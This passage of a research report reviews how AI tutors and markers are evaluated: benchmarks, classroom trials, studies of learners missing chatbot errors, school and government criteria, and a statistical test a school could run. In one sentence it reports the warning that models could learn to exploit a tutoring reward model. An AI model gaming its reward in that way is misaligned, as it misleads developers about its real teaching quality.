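| GPT-4o | 90% | 37% | 50% | 46% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 57% | 64% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 88% | 47% | 6% | 5% |

GPT-4o solved nine in ten problems but found the student's first wrong step in fewer than four in ten. *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024), which supplied the wrong solutions used in this test, had already reported that models solve such problems well but struggle to locate a student's error. Qwen2.5-Math, a model tuned for mathematics, almost never wrote a better reply than the teacher.

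Across the eight models that Macina and colleagues tested, the correlation between solving problems and beating the teacher's reply is about −0.06, so one skill hardly predicts the other. LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching, had the best score for solving and tied for the best win rate against the teacher. These results fit a weaker claim better than they fit the paper's conclusion that subject expertise and teaching skill form a trade-off.

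Some of the gap also comes from instructions. GPT-4o's win rate rose from 50% to 82% when the prompt listed the desired teaching behaviour, but most other models gained little or nothing. *SIT-Eval* (2026) scores tutors turn by turn, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It likewise reports significant differences between general models given a minimal prompt and those given twelve teaching rules.

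The reward model was trained on pairs that mostly reflect the form of a reply, so it might miss hallucinations and give a high score to a gentle hint based on a false diagnosis, like reply B above. Macina and colleagues warn that developers' models could learn to exploit the reward model.

### TutorBench and its rubrics

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) covers six high-school subjects, including biology, chemistry and computer science. It has 1,490 examples, 828 of them with images such as photographs of handwritten work. A model has to adapt an explanation to a confused student, assess a student's solution, or give a hint. Experts wrote between 3 and 39 criteria for each example. A model earns 5 points for meeting a critical criterion and 1 for meeting any other, and loses 5 for a serious fault, such as revealing the answer when the task was to give a hint. The score is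 calculated as in HealthBench.

The grader, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with human experts slightly more than the experts agreed with one another (0.78 against 0.75). At launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 55.7%, followed by GPT-5 with 55.3%. These scores are not rates of correct statements, because truthfulness is only one of eight aspects that the criteria cover and the researchers kept only examples on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50%.

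Later scores are another sign that tutoring skill doesn't simply follow general ability. On Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard, GPT-5.2 scores 53.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.0%, both slightly below their 2025 predecessors. Meta's Muse Spark is the exception, at 68.6%. The leaderboard doesn't yet include the strongest models of late 2026.

TutorBench can also penalise good teaching. Srinivasa and colleagues tested ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed with teachers, and it scored 46.9%, about eight points below GPT-5 without study mode. Study mode often gives part of an explanation and then asks the student a question, but TutorBench marks a single reply, so the student never gets to answer. This doesn't fully explain the lower score, because even study mode's complete replies met fewer criteria. In one case it praised a wrong solution that GPT-5 had corrected.

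*Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) compared the criteria of four tutoring benchmarks and found that several use different terms for the same thing, whether the chatbot reveals the answer. Tutoring benchmarks differ more in where their dialogues come from. *From Solver to Tutor* (2026) uses a model to write the dialogues in its benchmark and has people check them, while *TutorMoments-Preview* draws on 462 transcripts of real tutoring in which teachers marked more than 1,500 key moments.

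All of these tests assume that the pupil asks for help. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports that students in a trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. Even a high benchmark score does not measure what happens in the other 83% of those sessions.

### Google's own trials of LearnLM

Google has tested its teaching models with people as well as on benchmarks. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), 189 educators played students in 1,333 blind comparisons, each between two models. Another 206 educators and specialists reviewed the conversations. The reviewers ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first for supporting learning goals, but the educators who had played students ranked it level with a version of ChatGPT. Google was evaluating its own model, and preferences between conversations don't show how often a model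 makes errors.

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the maths platform Eedi report on a classroom trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats LearnLM drafted the messages, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

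The tutors approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. Google and Eedi report five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. But the tutors looked for these errors afterwards, and only in the 926 messages they had edited or rewritten, so the figure excludes any errors in the 2,691 messages they had approved unchanged. If 1% of those approved messages contained an error, the overall rate would be about 0.9%.

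The trial also hardly tested diagnosis, the step on which models did so badly in MathTutorBench, because LearnLM was given more information than most tutors get. Its prompt contained the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it.

After a chat with supervised LearnLM, pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so the advantage is uncertain. The trial is better evidence that a supervised AI tutor does no worse than a human one. It didn't test what happens when pupils receive LearnLM's drafts without supervision.

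Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its main Gemini models. Several of these were tested in *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study by the company Handshake AI in which no human checked the AI tutors' messages. The 2,383 participants had an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor or no tutoring, and were tested before and after on questions like those in the GRE, a US exam for postgraduate applicants. The average gain with AI was 0.6 percentage points smaller than with a human tutor (90% interval −2.2 to +1.0). This met the study's standard for equivalence, though the result for verbal questions alone did not. Participants with AI tutors gained about 6 points more than those with no tutoring, which is between one and two more correct answers out of 27. Among the students with the strongest maths, four of the five highest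 average gains came with Gemini tutors, though this was an exploratory result.

Schools want learning gains, but these don't show how many errors a tutor made, because good explanations can outweigh bad ones. Students in *StudentBench* could press a button to disagree with the AI's answer to a practice problem. Those tutored by GPT-5.4 mini did so on about 11% of the maths problems they answered, the highest share for any tutor. Northcutt and colleagues note that these disagreements are not confirmed errors. Students may have disputed some correct answers, and they would not have disputed wrong answers that looked right to them.

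### Do AI marks agree with human marks?

Schools and exam boards also want to know whether software can mark work. If marks lie on a scale, simple agreement is a poor measure, because a marker who is one mark out is much closer than one who is four marks out. Cohen's kappa, in its basic form, treats the two alike. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

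where $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that got mark $i$ from one marker and $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if each marker had given the same set of marks but in no relation to the other's. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

In this invented example, a teacher and two AI markers grade eight essays from 1 to 6:

| | Marks | Same mark as the teacher | Weighted kappa with the teacher |
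|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 | | |
| AI marker A | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 0 of 8 | 0.75 |
| AI marker B | 4, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 2 | 6 of 8 | 0 |

A never gives the same mark as the teacher but puts the essays in the right order. Its average squared difference from the teacher's marks is 1, compared with 4 expected by chance, so its kappa is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. B gives the same mark as the teacher on six essays but gets the weakest and the strongest badly wrong. Its average squared difference is 2.25, the same as expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.

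A marker can have a high kappa and still be seriously wrong about who passes. If the pass mark is 4, the teacher passes three pupils and A passes five. Subtracting one mark from all of A's grades would fix this, but no such adjustment would help B.

If A marks the essays again and gives the same marks, its kappa with itself is 1, even though it is one mark too generous every time. Agreement on re-marking therefore measures only consistency and is no evidence that the marks are right. Consistency still matters for fairness, because without it a pupil's grade would depend on when the software read the essay. Agreement with one teacher doesn't prove the marks are right either, since teachers also disagree with each other. Evaluators usually compare the software's kappa with a human marker to the kappa between two human markers working independently.

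The Learning Agency's *Educational AI Leaderboard* compares models on marking persuasive essays and spotting misconceptions in maths, using private test sets to limit leakage. MathTutorBench includes a simpler marking task, where a model only has to say whether a pupil's solution is right. Half of the 2,004 solutions contain a mistake. LearnLM 1.5 Pro had the best F1 score, 0.75, and GPT-4o scored 0.67. If F1 is calculated in the usual way for detecting mistakes, a program that called every solution wrong would also score 0.67, because it would catch every mistake and be right half the time.

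These results come from older models and one kind of maths problem, so they are weak evidence about marking in other subjects. Macina and colleagues also don't report how often a model gave the same verdict twice.

### How often feedback is false

Written feedback can be wrong even when the mark is right. The University of Wollongong reports on SmartTest, a chatbot that questioned law students and commented on their answers. In the first three rounds, which used problem scenarios, 40% to 54% of conversations contained at least one piece of inaccurate or misleading feedback. In the last two rounds, which used simpler short-answer questions, 6% to 27% did.

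Small models, which a school could run on its own computers, vary widely in factual accuracy. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tested 11 of them as programming tutors for middle-school students, and their scores ranged from 41% to 94%. The weaker ones invented functions for the programming blocks. The benchmark has only 17 questions, so those percentages probably correspond to 7 and 16 correct answers. A different set of questions could easily change the models' ranking.

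In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of feedback on statistics exams, one comment on a table of dog and cat owners mentioned birds and fish that weren't in it. A student would probably notice this error and might only lose some time. Wrong explanations of statistical concepts are a greater concern in the study, because they sound convincing and students aren't used to receiving false information in class.

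There is less evidence about AI-written lessons. In *StudentBench*, 51 expert tutors compared pairs of lesson plans, partly on the accuracy of the examples and answer keys. These comparisons rank the models but do not measure the share of lessons that contain a false statement.

### Do learners notice, and do they learn the errors?

In the most direct test, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, had an online textbook and a search engine, and could earn a small bonus for reporting problems. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

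Some participants may have noticed errors without reporting them, but their work suggests that most didn't notice them. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those who didn't. Errors lowered scores more for people who knew less about the subject. Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which does little to protect a beginner. Participants who trusted the chatbot less caught more errors.

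Another experiment seems to point the other way. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners to receive either no feedback on twelve maths problems or feedback that was always accurate, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved more than those who had none. They also spent longer on the task and were more confused. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

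The two findings are compatible if the effect of errors depends on whether people notice them. People soon notice when a tutor is wrong every time, but find it much harder to catch an occasional error from one that is usually right. The group closest to the second case, whose feedback was wrong half the time, did not do significantly better than people who got no feedback. But the study tested people on the same questions before and after, so it can't show whether anyone applied a false idea to new problems.

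Classroom trials rarely separate the effect of AI errors from other effects. The Hechinger Report describes a trial in which students who practised with a version of ChatGPT set up as a tutor did no better on a later test than students who practised alone. The researchers mainly attribute this to students asking for the answers, but ChatGPT's mistakes may also have contributed.

Warnings and changes of style have had mixed results. In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that shorter replies helped learners detect faulty logic. Learners were less likely to adopt a chatbot's wrong answers when it always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed, perhaps because a warning on every answer doesn't help learners tell right answers from wrong ones.

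The evidence is thinnest for children. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) studied 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. Some saw a warning that the tutor, a cartoon fox, could make mistakes, while the others saw a message asking them only to read carefully. Pupils who saw the warning asked for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75, but made about as many errors. The researchers had written all the fox's hints in advance and all were correct, so the experiment could not test whether a warning would help pupils recognise a false hint.

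## Education: the criteria schools and authorities use to judge AI tools

Tutoring benchmarks compare models on a fixed set of dialogues, but a school usually has to judge a finished product that its pupils will use with its own curriculum. Few schools have staff who could run a benchmark. Researchers, government departments and universities have therefore written lists of criteria that a teacher, a buyer or a student can apply by trying the tool and reading its output.

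These lists cover matters that most benchmarks don't, such as privacy and whether a teacher can edit feedback before a pupil sees it. But they rarely specify how many answers to check, how to choose them or how many errors are too many. A teacher who tries three questions on a tool that gets 10% of answers wrong has a 73% chance of seeing no errors.

Lists for buyers have the same gap. F3 Law's *Procurement Benchmarks for AI in K-12* (2024) includes factual accuracy among the outcomes that US school districts should measure. AI for Education's *The Top 6 Questions for Schools to Ask Gen AI Edtech Companies* advises schools to ask how a product shows uncertainty and what controls the vendor has to identify and reduce hallucinations. It says schools need to know how likely hallucinations are, but a vendor could answer by describing its controls without giving a rate. The accuracy item in Orbis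 Cascade Alliance's *Assessment & Policies*, written for higher education, begins "How frequently", so it at least asks for a count.

### The Center for Assessment's criteria for AI feedback

In 2025 the Center for Assessment, a US nonprofit, published *Ten Criteria for Evaluating the Quality, Relevance and Usability of Generative AI*, by Yu and Evans. It is for teachers and school leaders who will use or buy AI tools that comment on students' work. Five criteria concern the feedback: accuracy, alignment with standards, clarity, specificity and prioritisation. The other five concern the product: whether teachers can customise the feedback, what evidence supports it, what kinds of student work it accepts, how it handles data, and how well it adapts to individual learners.

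The first criterion is called "Accuracy/ Hallucination". Yu and Evans define hallucination as information that is "factually incorrect, irrelevant, or unverifiable", even when the wording is fluent and confident. This definition is broader than NIST's in one respect, because it includes comments that are true but irrelevant. Yu and Evans warn that students may not notice hallucinated feedback and could learn something wrong from it.

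Their guiding question for teachers is whether they can rely on the feedback to be "factually correct" and to fit the student's work, or must double-check it for errors and invented information. The question covers both factuality and faithfulness, so a comment that correctly explains how to use a semicolon would still fail if the essay had no semicolon error. However, a careful teacher would want to double-check feedback from any current tool, so the question doesn't separate a tool that is wrong 1% of the time from one that is wrong 20%.

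The seventh criterion, on validity and reliability, is more useful for that purpose. Yu and Evans tell schools to find out whether anyone has tested the tool, whether it gives consistent feedback to students working on the same task, and whether the company shares "evidence—not just claims". A school could use this criterion to ask for the number of comments tested, the markers' qualifications and the share of comments with errors. To check consistency, it could also submit the same essay twice, since two students' essays will differ and may deserve different feedback.

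Yu and Evans suggest using the list as a rubric for choosing tools, a checklist for reviewing feedback, and a guide for discussion in staff training or school and district decisions. They base the criteria on research about effective feedback. They set no scale or pass mark, and they don't report testing whether two teachers who applied the criteria to the same tool would agree.

### TEACH-AI

In *Rethinking AI Evaluation through TEACH-AI*, Ding and Magerko (2025) criticize most evaluations of educational AI for focusing on technical measures such as accuracy and neglecting learners' agency, the classroom context and ethics. Their framework has ten components, none of which is factual accuracy. The table paraphrases the questions in their sample checklist.

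| Component | What the user judges |
|---|---|
| Explainability | Whether the AI explains its decisions clearly, and how one would verify the explanation |
| Helpfulness | Whether it supports the user's goal |
| Adaptivity | How quickly it gives adaptive feedback |
| Consistency | Whether it behaves the same way across conditions, prompts and contexts |
| Learning exploration | Whether it encourages creativity, critical thinking, motivation and emotional connection |
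| System usability | Whether it is easy to use |
| Responsibility and ethics | Whether it treats different users fairly, and whether anyone has audited its safety or privacy |
| Accessibility | Whether it adapts to the user's access needs |
| Workflow and coordination | Whether everyone's role was clear |
| Refinement | Whether the feedback identifies what needs correcting |

Ding and Magerko derived the components from a review of 126 sources on how people evaluate AI in education: 78 journal articles, 27 conference papers, and 21 books and other publications. They coded recurring themes and discussed their interpretations with a senior faculty adviser each week. They also sorted the sources into three periods. The counts for those periods (37, 43 and 36) add up to 116, and Ding and Magerko don't explain the missing ten.

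A user can answer each question with yes or no, or on a scale, and combine the answers into an index. Some questions measure their component poorly. For example, a tutor that instantly gave the wrong diagnosis would do well on adaptivity. Ding and Magerko also suggest more technical indicators, including the stability of output across runs, but don't specify how many runs to use. None of the ten items would reliably reveal an error that a tutor repeats every time.

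Ding and Magerko call the current version "primarily conceptual". They report no test with teachers or students, and leave work with those groups to later versions. The literature review suggests that the ten components matter to researchers, but it doesn't show that a tool with a high index teaches better or makes fewer mistakes.

### What official standards require

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out product safety standards, last updated on 19 January 2026. The Department wrote them mainly for companies that supply schools and colleges. Several of them bear on accuracy:

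- Suppliers should not exaggerate what a product can do, and should support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence".
- They should complete "sufficient testing" with a diverse and realistic range of users and uses, and test new versions for safety before release.
- The product should "consistently perform as intended".
- It should not flatter or mislead users, or show "absolute, or unjustified confidence".

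The standard on confidence would cover the study assistant's phrase "without any doubt". But the Department sets no maximum error rate and doesn't define how much testing is sufficient. It expects products for learners to report how often pupils ask the system to do their thinking for them, but not how often the system's explanations are wrong.

The standards can also conflict with other criteria. The Department expects products to avoid cultivating personal relationships with learners, while a user of the TEACH-AI checklist would give credit for emotional connection. A school that combined several lists would have to decide which takes priority.

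These standards are advice, but suppliers and schools must follow the relevant laws, which the Department lists separately. These laws include data protection law, the Equality Act 2010, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the General Product Safety Regulations 2005. None of them sets an error rate for an AI tutor's explanations.

Part of the advice may become compulsory. In November 2026 the Department began consulting on a certification scheme for education technology. It would run the scheme itself and might legally require companies to join if too few did so voluntarily (Lucas, *Ed tech certification scheme*, 2026). The proposals cover AI tutoring tools (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026). Certification would depend on safety requirements, such as minimising the risk of emotional or developmental harm, so a certified AI tutor could still make many factual errors.

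Australia and New Zealand share an assessment scheme for school software called Safer Technologies for Schools (ST4S). Its organisers released a pilot AI module with controls for security, privacy and safety. ST4S requires suppliers to test in the same three areas, by checking whether users can get round the product's restrictions, whether personal information reaches the model, and whether the product generates inappropriate content. These tests don't cover the accuracy of the product's answers, so an AI tutor could pass them all and still teach students to add fractions incorrectly.

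The European Union's AI Act includes a binding rule on accuracy, but it doesn't apply yet. The Act imposes duties on the providers and users of "high-risk" systems, and Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists accuracy and human oversight among them. HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* gives 2 December 2027 as the date for high-risk systems in education. The Act covers specific educational uses, such as deciding admissions and evaluating learning outcomes, so it applies more clearly to software that marks exams than to a chatbot that answers homework questions. Providers will have to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set a figure, but a school could compare the declared level with its own results.

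Another weakness of rules that companies can satisfy with documents is that they may not test whether systems work safely in real conditions. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten education platforms, makes this criticism of existing approaches in written evidence to the UK Parliament and calls for independent audits of what the systems do. The institute carries out such audits, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but the English standards don't require any particular number of tests, which supports its point.

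### Checklists for students and staff

Other lists help people to check a single answer. Idaho Pressbooks' *Evaluating AI Outputs and Interactions*, a textbook chapter for college teachers, teaches an "ABC" check:

- **Accuracy and evidence:** the reader picks out the exact claim, confirms that its source exists and checks that the source supports it.
- **Bias and perspective:** the reader looks for missing viewpoints and hidden assumptions, such as a group project that requires every student to own a laptop.
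- **Context and relevance:** the reader checks whether the answer fits the task, the course level and any required sources.

A separate check covers the conversation. The reader considers whether a leading question or an objection pushed the model towards its answer.

The check for fit can catch errors that a fact-check would miss. In one of the chapter's examples, a nursing teacher asks for a lab activity based on the college's own safety protocol. The AI produces a sensible activity supported by a real health website but never uses the protocol. Simplified summaries also need care. In a study the chapter describes, Isch and colleagues had five models summarise research that reported only associations. When asked for plain words and short sentences, all five made more causal claims than the original abstracts did.

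Some common advice is less reliable. The University of Edinburgh gives students and staff sound advice to verify facts in reputable sources, but it also tells them to query suspicious output in a follow-up prompt, which can lead the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In an example from Idaho Pressbooks, ChatGPT correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then switched to India when the user asked whether it was sure. Edinburgh also suggests lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to get more factual answers. This makes answers vary less, but if the most probable answer is wrong, the model will give it more often.

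There is little evidence that people who use these checklists catch more errors. Idaho Pressbooks mentions a small pilot of a similar list, the FLUF Test, in pharmacy education. Some participants wanted clearer guidance on judging specificity and depth, which is useful for revising the list but doesn't show how many errors they found. In the experiment by Li, Song and colleagues, learners reported few of the planted errors, which gives some reason for doubt, although they weren't using a checklist. A direct test would be to give a checklist to a random half of a class, plant errors in the answers, and count both the errors each group found and the correct statements it wrongly rejected.

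### The ABC check applied to the Great Fire answer

The table applies the ABC check to the study assistant's six sentences about the Great Fire of London, assuming that the pupil has the textbook chapter and checks every sentence.

| Sentence | Most useful check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Began in 1665 | Look for the claim in another trustworthy source | Caught, but only outside the chapter, which has the same misprint |
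| 2. Burned for ten days | Compare with the chapter | Caught |
| 3. Destroyed St Paul's | Check that the answer uses the required source | Caught as an addition, though true |
| 4. Tarrowby's book | Search for the exact title | Caught |
| 5. St Paul's may have survived | Look for the claim in another trustworthy source | Falsehood caught, contradiction of sentence 3 missed |
| 6. Six deaths, without any doubt | Compare with the chapter | Caught, because the chapter allows for more deaths |

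Few pupils would do all this. Idaho Pressbooks recommends checking one consequential claim and using one or two methods for each part of the check. A pupil who checked sentence 3 would find it true and might then trust the other five.

The check is weakest at detecting inconsistency. It has no step for comparing sentences 3 and 5, so the pupil would notice the contradiction only by chance. It also has no step for sending the same prompt again, although the chapter explains that a regenerated answer can change without any new information. The closest methods are asking again in neutral words and comparing the answers before and after an objection.

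Suppose the assistant is asked three times how long the fire burned, and answers four days twice and ten days once. A pupil who asks once will probably get the right answer, four days, and correctly accept it, while a classmate may get the wrong one. Both could check their own answer perfectly and still not discover that the tool is unreliable, because that requires asking the same question repeatedly.

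### A test that a school could run

A school can do this with 50 questions, three runs of each and two teachers as markers.

1. **Choose the questions.** Teachers list questions that pupils might ask about the term's topics and draw 50 at random. They avoid several questions on the same fact.
2. **Write the answers and rules first.** They check each reference answer against a source other than the textbook, in case of a misprint. They also decide which source wins in a conflict, whether a true addition counts as an error, and what makes an error serious.
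3. **Collect 150 answers.** Someone asks each question three times, in a new conversation each time, through an ordinary pupil account. They record the date and the version of the product.
4. **Mark them separately.** The two teachers receive the answers in random order and mark each one right, wrong or declined. The school calculates their agreement before they discuss anything, and a third teacher settles the remaining disputes.
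5. **Report by answer and by question.** The results should include the share of wrong answers, the number of questions with at least one wrong answer, the number with mixed results, and the refusals.

At three minutes per answer, the marking takes each teacher seven and a half hours. An invented set of results shows why the school needs more than one figure:

| Result over three runs | Questions | Wrong answers |
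|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 44 | 0 |
| Wrong once | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong every time | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 50 | 10 |

The tool gave 10 wrong answers out of 150 (6.7%), but it failed at least once on six of the 50 questions (12%). With a single run, the school would have found the two persistent errors and, on average, only one or two of the four occasional ones. Three runs still miss many occasional errors. If the tool gets a question wrong 10% of the time, three runs have only a 27% chance of revealing it.

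The result is also imprecise. For six questions out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.5% to 24%. Even a perfect result leaves a good deal of doubt. If $p$ is the true share of questions on which the tool would fail at least once in three runs, the chance of finding no failures in 50 independent questions is $(1-p)^{50}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, comes from

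$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%.$$

A school that finds no errors can therefore conclude only that the true rate is probably below about 6%. It can't use 150 in the formula instead of 50, which would give 2%, because three answers to the same question aren't independent. The 6% limit also holds only if the markers notice every error. If they miss one faulty question in five, it rises to about 7%.

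The same formula gives the number of questions needed to rule out a lower rate:

| True failure rate | Chance of a perfect result on 50 questions | Questions without a failure needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |

A school that requires a tool to make no errors in 50 questions would reject most very bad tools, but it would also reject a tool with a 1% failure rate about 39% of the time. The school might therefore apply that rule only to serious errors and allow a few minor ones, as long as it sets the limits before anyone sees the results.

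Fifty questions are usually too few to tell which of two similar products is more reliable. Suppose tool A fails on three questions and tool B fails on seven, including one that A also fails. That leaves two questions that only A fails and six that only B fails. If the tools were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 29% of the time.

The results apply only to questions like those in the sample. A tool that passes a test of history facts may still fail when a pupil asks a follow-up question or submits an essay, and a new version of the model may behave differently. The University of Virginia's *Critical Evaluation of AI Outputs* advises teachers to reassess AI tools before each semester. Schools that do this should include some new questions each time, in case the supplier has seen the old ones and corrected only those answers.
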